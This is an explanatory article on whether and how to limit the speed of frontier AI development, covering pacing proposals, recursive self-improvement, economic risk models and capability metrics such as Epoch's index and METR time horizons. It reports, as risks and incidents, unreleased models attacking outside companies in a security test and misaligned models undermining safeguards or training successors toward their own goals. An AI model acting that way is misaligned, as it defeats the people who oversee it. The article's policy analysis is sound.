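# Safe and Unsafe Rates of Frontier AI Development: Definitions, Measurements and Legal Tests

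## What it means to regulate the speed of AI development

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems yet built, whether or not the public can use them. A few companies make them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most earlier proposals for regulating these models concerned what a given model can do, or what people may do with it. Since mid-2026, employees and chief executives of these companies have also backed limits on how fast the best models improve, so that research on keeping AI systems safe and under control has time to catch up. Critics doubt the danger, or distrust companies that ask for rules on their own industry.

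### Level, rate and acceleration

"Too fast" could refer to several quantities, and a law has to specify which one. Suppose an agency scores every model on a single index. The best score starts at 100, rises by 15 points a year for three years, and then rises by 30 points a year for two years.

| Year | Best score at year's end | Points gained | Gain as a multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
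| 1 | 115 | 15 | n/a |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 145 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 175 | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 205 | 30 | 1 |

The score is a capability level, the points gained per year are the rate of progress, and the increase from 15 points a year to 30 is an acceleration.

A rule about the level might forbid developers to build anything above 150 without approval. They reach that point in year 4, and the rule applies in the same way whether they took two months of that year to get there (at 30 points a year) or four (at 15). A rule about the rate might cap progress at 20 points a year, which would slow developers in both of the last two years. They could still reach 205, but getting there from 145 would take three years instead of two.

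A rule that limits acceleration can forbid a rate of progress one year and allow it the next. If the law forbids a gain of more than one and a half times the previous year's, developers break it in year 4 but comply in year 5, though they are moving just as fast, because the year 4 gain of 30 points has become the standard of comparison. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the baseline (the period used for comparison) at years 1 to 3. Even then, an industry that had gained 30 points every year from the beginning would never break the rule.

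Whether the level, rate or acceleration of AI capabilities matters most depends on the concern. The level matters if the concern is a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, and reaching that level slowly helps only if people use the extra time. The rate matters if the concern is that safety research falls further behind each year. Acceleration matters most to people who expect AI systems to speed up their own development.

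### How a frontier model comes about

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and other data by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights). This takes many thousands of chips and often months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but little ability to carry out instructions. Developers build that ability in later training by showing the model examples of good work, then letting it attempt tasks while an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

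In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who attributes the newest capabilities mostly to longer and larger training after pretraining, run on older computing clusters. If Hammond is right, a company that delays its next pretraining run can still improve the models it has.

The next stage is internal use, in which the company's staff, and AI agents working for them, use the new model before any customer sees it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, observe that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

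Release is the wrong stage for a speed rule, even though it is the stage outsiders can see. During the months of internal use before release, a model can already write the code and run the experiments that go into its successor, and a law that applies only from the release date does not cover this work. Release dates also distort measurement. If a company holds back its gains and publishes them all at once, the public record shows a sudden jump, even if its researchers advanced at a steady rate.

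Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. It is partial while people still take part in the work and full when nobody does. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts, I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

Writers do not always say which of the two they mean. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, applies it to AI's growing role in building the next generation, and says that this "is starting to happen". The two statements are consistent because the later essay uses the term more broadly,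 not because anybody built a fully autonomous system between June and September.

Favaro and Clark's essay contains a good deal of evidence about the partial form. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem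 and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

The evidence is thinner on how well models choose what to work on. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model of April 2026 made the better suggestion 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A separate Claude judged these comparisons, and all of these data come from a company with an interest in the result. Still, they reasonably support the modest claim that people still choose the direction of the research but do less and less of the other work.

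How much of the work humans do matters to any speed rule because people are slow. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, and reports that human review of code has already become such a bottleneck. Hammond makes the same point about the industry, where the time people need has so far automatically created gaps between one model and the next. Full recursive self-improvement would remove those gaps. Favaro and Clark expect that progress would then depend only on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found more efficient methods. They also take seriously the possibility that a lack of chips, energy or research judgment stalls the trend first, though they think this is unlikely.

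### How speed became a policy question

The June essay argued for having an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, although Fortune (2026) reported it as a call for an industry-wide pause. The essay predicted that Anthropic would use the option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that a company that stopped alone would change who was in the lead and accomplish little else. It also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the essay left all three open.

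In July, unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against new capabilities, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

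On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help with the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The signers say that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For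 Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the statement asks for preparation and does not call for a change in the current pace of development.

People with very different expectations could sign such a text. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, a signer whom thezvi quotes, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Dean Ball, who also signed, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence.

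Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that the July incident had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. His plan has three steps.

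1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

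Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the first step. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorses the plan. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that none of the companies behind the proposal had named a forthcoming model that it would delay, and that nobody had said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations.

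That complaint was fair in September. OpenAI had paused some training for about two weeks that summer, but in response to its own incidents and not under any common standard. Anthropic's delay came to light later. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors in an October 26 filing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and in November Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks.

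### What pacing is, and four ways to bring it about

Fist and Khan complain that "pacing" is vague, and they have a point. The most usable definition is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has also published detailed plans for slowing AI development. It defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified capability level. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

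Even if advocates agreed on a definition, they would want different things. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly than they otherwise would, starting now. Ball envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". On the invented index, Ball could accept 30 points a year but wants a way to prevent 300. Both men call what they want pacing, but a single numerical limit probably wouldn't satisfy both.

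A pause sets the rate of development to zero. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded one in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Pausing and pacing overlap somewhat, since AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as its first and simplest option for pacing, to last until regulators have rules under which training can resume.

Delayed release withholds new models from the public without slowing their development. In response to Amodei, Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In the example, the best model stands at 145 at the end of year 3. A year later, it would still stand at 145 under a pause and might stand at 160 under pacing. Under delayed release, the public would still have the model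 at 145, while the company would have one at 175 that it could use to build the next. This may protect the public from misuse for a while, but it does nothing about recursive self-improvement. It also widens the gap between the capabilities companies have and those available to everyone else, which Fist and Khan count among the dangers.

Proposals for pacing AI development fall into four groups. The most direct is to measure the speed of development and cap it. Regulators would track the best models, including unreleased ones, on a capability index or similar measure, and would act when the rate of improvement or its acceleration exceeded a set limit. This requires a measure that companies cannot game, and one supporter of pacing quoted by thezvi admits having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

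A waiting period limits the speed of development without requiring a measure of AI progress. A developer may finish a new model but must wait a fixed time before using it to develop further models. AI Futures Project suggests perhaps nine months, while Amodei's November proposal is 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, models can help build their successors in at most about four rounds a year, however large the gain from each round. The rule therefore has little effect if AI contributes little to AI research, and the most effect if the feared acceleration is real. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid can accept a rule they expect to slow development only slightly.

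Restrictions on computing power limit an input to AI development. In one version, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors can measure computing more easily than progress. But a limit on computing doesn't fix the rate of progress, because a company that discovers a more efficient method will get more progress out of the same 5%.

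Finally, governments could let development continue only after the developer has shown that the next step is safe. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Regulators might also set a risk ceiling, which is a maximum permitted probability of a stated harm over a stated period. AI Futures Project regards this as the best regime in principle but among the hardest to run well, because it relies on outside assessors whose estimates are partly subjective and whom companies will press to be lenient. The regime sets no speed limit, so a company with convincing evidence of safety could go as fast as it liked.

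## Why speed might be dangerous, and the case against limiting it

### Four meanings of unsafe speed

People who call the speed of AI development unsafe may mean that capabilities are improving faster than safeguards, that companies take steps too large to test, that humans no longer take part in the work, or that society can't adapt in time. A rule that addresses one of these dangers may do little about the others.

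The worry about safeguards is the easiest to state exactly. Let C be the capability level of the best model and G the highest level that existing safeguards (tests, monitoring, security and so on) can handle. Development is safe in this sense as long as C ≤ G. If C rises by c points a year and G by g points, the margin between them shrinks whenever c > g. Suppose the best model is at 145 on the invented index, safeguards can handle a model at 175, and the two levels rise by 30 and 20 points a year respectively. The margin then shrinks by 10 points a year and disappears after three years.

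Safeguards depend partly on AI, so slowing capability growth also slows their improvement. Amodei has argued that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. Suppose safeguards gain g = a + bc points a year when capability gains c, where a is the yearly gain from human work and the passage of time, and b is the number of points safeguards gain for each point of capability. If b is less than 1, the margin holds only when c ≤ a/(1 − b). With a = 5 and b = 0.5, safeguards gain 20 points a year when capability gains 30, as in the example. If developers slow down to 20, safeguards gain only 15 and the margin still shrinks, so developers would have to slow down to 10.

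If b is 1 or more, better models strengthen safeguards at least as fast as they outgrow them, so this argument gives no reason to slow down. If a is zero and b is 0.5, each point of progress reduces the margin by half a point, whatever the speed. Safeguards then fail when the best model reaches 205, and a slowdown only delays that failure. A speed limit therefore helps only through a, the protection that builds up with time, and governments can raise the safe speed by funding more of it.

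Nobody has measured a or b. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company make its own estimate of how fast it could advance safely with its current procedures, and commit to going no faster. The commitment would lapse if it made the company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This is a large exception, because every company in the industry thinks its rivals are less careful than it is.

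A yearly rate also doesn't show how large each step is. Developers could gain 30 points in a year through thirty models that each add a point, or through one model that adds all 30. Testers who need two months per model couldn't keep up with thirty models, and they might not know what to look for in a model that gained 30 points at once. Fist and Khan point to Claude Mythos, which was markedly better at cybersecurity than earlier models, and can't rule out that automated research would produce jumps of that size every week or every day. AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need explicit contingency plans in case a training run produces a more capable model than they expected.

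When humans drop out of the work, a model with harmful tendencies could shape its successors. Fist and Khan worry that such a model could undermine the safeguards its developers had planned for the next one. AI Futures Project worries that the model could train its successor to serve its own goals. Even a fully automated company that gained only 10 points a year would run this risk, so capping the rate of progress wouldn't remove it, though a cap would give people more time to check the work.

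How much time society needs depends on the threat. Fist and Khan observe that defenders can use a new model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers have anything comparable, and that the US government already has a 30-day early access program. They think it would be much harder to protect people from engineered viruses in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that only alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) must be solved in advance, and that every other problem can be left to an aligned superintelligence. That could work for problems that arise only after superintelligence does, but an engineered pandemic could come well before then.

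### When slowing down lowers risk

Slow development has its own danger, because the world spends longer with whatever risky models it already has. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each unit of capability gained, however quickly developers gain it.

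Suppose operating frontier models carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and each 10-point step carries a separate 1% chance. Going from 145 to 205 takes six steps. At 30 points a year, developers reach 205 in two years, for a total risk of about 8%. At 10 points a year, they take six years, and the total risk rises to about 12%. The slower path is safer only if people use the added time to make the steps or the models less dangerous. If safety research halved all of these risks, the slower path's total would fall to about 6%.

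Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the monthly hazard as (h + k × speed) × e^(−K), where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. If a company halves its speed, it halves the monthly danger from steps but takes twice as many months to reach the same capability, so the total danger from steps stays the same and the total from h doubles. Only a larger K can make up for that increase. A month's pause is therefore worthwhile if the safety research done in that month removes more future danger than the month of waiting adds.

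Gan's worked scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In it, development at full speed carries a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of control over AI. A one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers that to 15%, because the first model is fairly safe to keep running and nearly all the risk comes from later development. Starting the pause after month 16.7 raises the risk, because the current model is by then dangerous itself and little development remains for the new safety research to make safer.

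These figures assume that slowing down works, so they are not evidence that it does. Gan took the 75% from AI Futures Project's example, and set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would lower the risk to about 40%, the same group's guess at what careful regulation could achieve. The scenario is more useful for showing what happens if that guess is wrong. If safety research achieves nothing, limits on computing power that slow development by a year raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that makes companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points.

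AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research and the risk of going too fast is highest. In this scenario, however, Gan finds that the earliest months are worth the most, even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. Pausing around the middle (month 9.2) lowers the risk more than pausing at once only if research becomes that much more productive and half of what researchers learned early on becomes obsolete. The difference is then only about three points. A regulator deciding when to slow development would therefore want to know how well today's safety methods carry over to stronger models.

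### Models of the best pace

Economists have asked the same question about risky technologies in general, and their answers depend heavily on how people learn about the danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether it will, but each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. If people initially think a disaster is 50% likely, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a rate of 20% a year, then after five years without one they should put the probability at about 27%.

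In this model, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. It should also adopt a technology more slowly if the technology improves faster, because the potential for damage grows with the technology's power, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long period of rapid growth that follows. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) restrict this result to technologies whose potential damage is large.

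The model assumes that society learns just as much by waiting as by using the technology. The economist Joshua Gans drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He finds that if people discover the harms of AI by using it, faster adoption is generally better because they discover problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. Both models concern adoption, however, and a company can use AI to automate its own research without anyone else adopting it.

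*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) covers both development and deployment, and both ways of learning. In its model, expansion is irreversible, the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the company either cares less about the harms than society does or gains more from success. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have expanded the technology by each date and changes as evidence comes in. A company that stays below the cap does no harm by going slower, because it can still stop if bad news arrives. The adaptive limit is also the only policy achieving this worst-case result that the regulator would still want to follow later.

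This is the strongest theoretical support for a speed limit, but it doesn't give the limit a value. The right limit is the path that the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. To find that path, the regulator would have to measure how far the technology had advanced and know how to weigh its benefits against its harms.

The best-known argument against limiting speed is in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology, society has to pass through all of the dangerous levels, and moving faster means spending less time at each. Standing still would then be the worst choice, since even a small constant danger eventually makes catastrophe certain. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily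 be high. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, presents this as a reason to think that faster may be safer.

The conclusion doesn't carry over so easily to AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss accelerating all technology at once. They accept that it may be better to speed up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. They also give an example in which acceleration is fatal. Safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, so the danger at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to the square root of (1 + t), the total danger over time is finite, and civilization has a chance of surviving forever. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. Supporters of pacing think some important safeguards for AI also improve only with time.

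Another question is how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a 2023 model by the economist Chad Jones, in which AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. Whether society should use AI depends crucially on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is an upper limit to how much consumption can benefit a person. If there is such a limit, even very fast growth can't justify a large chance of extinction. Damon Binder, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found it worrying that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to accept even more risk.

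Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, would often accept much higher risks. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since they will all die eventually and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Someone with 40 years left, who might live for 1,000 years if things go well, would gain life expectancy even with a 90% chance of dying at once. Bostrom's more detailed models also account for safety progress and for the lower value of very distant years. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy for many parameter settings is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

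Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom warns that he has left out the impersonal perspective, on which the aim is to minimize the risk of extinction. That omission matters a great deal because future generations, if they count, would lose almost nothing from a ten-year delay and everything from extinction.

### Objections to a speed limit

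One objection to slowing AI development is that it would delay the cures and economic growth AI will bring. Fist and Khan take this seriously, but reply that companies could move talent and computing power from automating AI research to spreading the AI that already exists. Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of the loss. Under its most cautious policy, customers receive nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the five-year loss could fall to about 4%. Customers would still lose half of the value in the first two years, and people who need a cure within that time might reasonably object.

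AI Futures Project concedes that pace is an "imperfect proxy" for what it cares about. If a company catches its model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, the group wants the company to withdraw the model until it can deal with the problem, and a speed limit doesn't require that. Limiting research to a fixed share of computing power also gains most of its extra time early, when the group thinks extra time is least useful. AI Futures Project still proposes such limits, partly because a government would find it harder to punish a particular company with a rule about computing power than with estimates of risk.

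A slowdown may also lead to faster development later. If a company keeps acquiring chips during a pause, it can develop faster afterwards than it would have without the pause. AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder", and fears a very fast advance if an international agreement collapsed. However, Gan finds that catching up can lower the risk. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start of the scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability. These results assume that the total danger of a step is the same however fast a company takes it. That assumption conflicts with the concern that some steps may be too fast to test, and Gan acknowledges that without it, faster catch-up could add risk.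 It would be safer to keep a speed limit in force after the pause ends.

Other critics doubt that using AI systems to do AI research will speed up progress much. The evidence was mixed in August 2026. Fist and Khan report that Anthropic's own measurements showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. They add that a shortage of computing power or data might keep progress at its present rate even if companies automate all of the research. Skills that improve in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also not carry over to messier work.

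If these doubts are right, a rule that applies only after a large acceleration will never apply, and its main burden will be the measurement it requires. A fixed cap on the rate of progress is harder to defend against the sceptics, because it could slow ordinary improvement that was never dangerous.

Opponents also suspect that large companies support limits because the limits would protect them from competition, and some designs would. A cap on how fast any company may improve its models would hold back a newcomer trying to catch up. If every company may spend 5% of its computing power on making models more capable, a company with ten times its rival's computing power may do ten times as much of this research. A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, because the leader has to stop there while everybody else catches up. The suspicion is a good reason to check who gains from a particular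 rule, but it doesn't count against every limit.

Finally, some people think no speed is safe. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In terms of the inequality, supporters of a ban think nobody yet knows how to raise G to the level of superintelligence, so a lower c would only postpone the disaster.

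The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Alibaba to illustrate the case against the ban. Shortly after the statement, the company's chief executive announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* responds that a moratorium is in each country's own interest under certain conditions.

A ban also leaves existing models in use. The first model in Gan's scenario is far safer than its successors, but if everyone stopped at that model for ten years and learned nothing about safety, the probability of catastrophe would still be about 25%. With safety research as productive as Gan assumes, it would stay below 3% however long the stop lasted. These numbers are as speculative as the rest of the scenario, but they suggest that supporters of a ban need a program of safety research as much as supporters of pacing do.

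### Preparing before deciding

The Institute for Progress thinks the government should build the ability to slow AI development before it decides whether to use it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find some evidence that companies are approaching full automation of AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They still think the possible harm justifies preparation. They also fear that, without a plan, a frightened public would demand something worse, such as the proposed ban on AI data centers, which would delay useful applications of AI along with risky research.

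Their version of pacing is conditional. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that research to serving customers and developing new applications, or to making further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defenses. The authors stress that AI might still improve much faster under this regime than it does today. They also hope that people who disagree about how far automation will go can agree on what should happen if it goes far.

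For the near term, the Institute for Progress recommends only measures that meet five criteria. Each should

- focus on serious and irreversible harms,
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible,
- be worthwhile even if automated research never becomes dangerous,
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

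The 23 measures that follow include laws requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They also include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would advise the government on these risks and work with industry on technology for verifying what AI developers are doing. Several other measures aim to extend the American lead in AI, which would give the government more time to act. In *Import AI 468* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic compares proposals like these to building the pedals and sensors of a car, which would help the industry slow down or change course in a crisis. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for increasing regulatory capacity now without significantly hindering innovation.

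The plan is easy to support partly because it postpones the hardest decisions. It doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and the Institute for Progress itself asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress remains exponential. AI Futures Project, whose members disagree about whether to slow development aggressively today, thinks it is risky to wait for a milestone such as the full automation of software engineering. The government might change its mind in the meantime, or companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached this one. The group therefore recommends trying moderate limits now, starting with a requirement that companies use 5 to 20% of their computing power for safety research.

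## Measuring how fast capabilities grow

A cap on the rate of progress needs a capability scale on which a point gained in one year means about the same as a point gained in another. Ranking models is not enough, because a regulator must compare the sizes of two gains to determine whether developers moved faster this year than last. The leading candidates in 2026 were the length of the tasks that models can complete, how accurately they predict text, and indices that combine many benchmarks.

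### Capability indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail almost everything on it and later models get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins about 50 benchmarks into one long scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

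where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.2, a model at 155 would score 73%, a model at 160 would score 88%, and a model at 165 would score 95%.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together, using a computer to search for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the method can compare two models with no benchmarks in common, as long as other models link them. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

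On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The rise has been close to a straight line, from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year.

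A law based on a straight trend line would be easy to write but would rely on uncertain scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five and a half months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI also publishes the range in which the next record should fall if the trend continues. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year right after Claude Fable 5 came out, a best score that started on the trend line would have stayed within that range until about mid-November, five months later. A careful regulator would then wait for at least one more model, in case the first score above the range was a fluke.

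Comparing one year with the next, as in the invented example at the start, works badly on the real data. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its March 2023 release, the longest lead of any model since then, according to Epoch AI. The next record, by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, was only 0.3 points higher. Over the following ten months, the best score rose by 16 points. Under a law that compared those two periods, progress would have appeared to speed up about sixtyfold, largely because one company had released an unusually good model early.

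A longer baseline helps, but the result still depends on how the analyst chooses it. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change in trend at April 2024 and found that progress became 1.9 times as fast. The newer figures of 14 and 6 points a year imply that it became 2.3 times as fast. Both analyses concern the same index and roughly the same speed-up, but the newer one leaves out models from before 2023 and sorts the rest by whether they are reasoning models. If a law had forbidden progress at more than twice the baseline rate, developers would have broken it according to the newer analysis but not the earlier one.

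Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI estimates all scores together and each new benchmark or model slightly shifts the earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in the earlier edition and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition. The difference equals less than a month of progress and is well within the uncertainty, but it could still decide a borderline case. A company that was within the limit when it finished a model might be over it after an update, so a law would have to name the edition that counts.

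Progress is harder to measure on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. On the invented benchmark, a model that improves from 150 to 155 on the index gains 23 percentage points, while one that improves from 165 to 170 gains only 3. Near the top, a lucky guess or a faulty question affects the score as much as a real improvement. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 97%, the equivalent of one wrong answer. A perfect score would show that a model is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but not how far above. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and the people who write them somewhat influence the measured rate of progress.

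A change in benchmarks may have made progress appear to speed up more than it did in 2024. Many of the benchmarks introduced from that year on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers train reasoning models for. They also tend to separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. The formula can correct for this sharper separation only if scores rise along a curve of the same shape on every benchmark. If that assumption is wrong, some of the measured speed-up comes from the change in tests.

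Epoch AI checked four measures for the acceleration and found it in three: the ECI, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizons described below. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. But it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. This one result therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration was an illusion.

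### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model completes half of the tasks. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, it would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These are all human times, and the model itself might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

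According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR's original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. The growth rate it gives depends heavily on the trend's start date.

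| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

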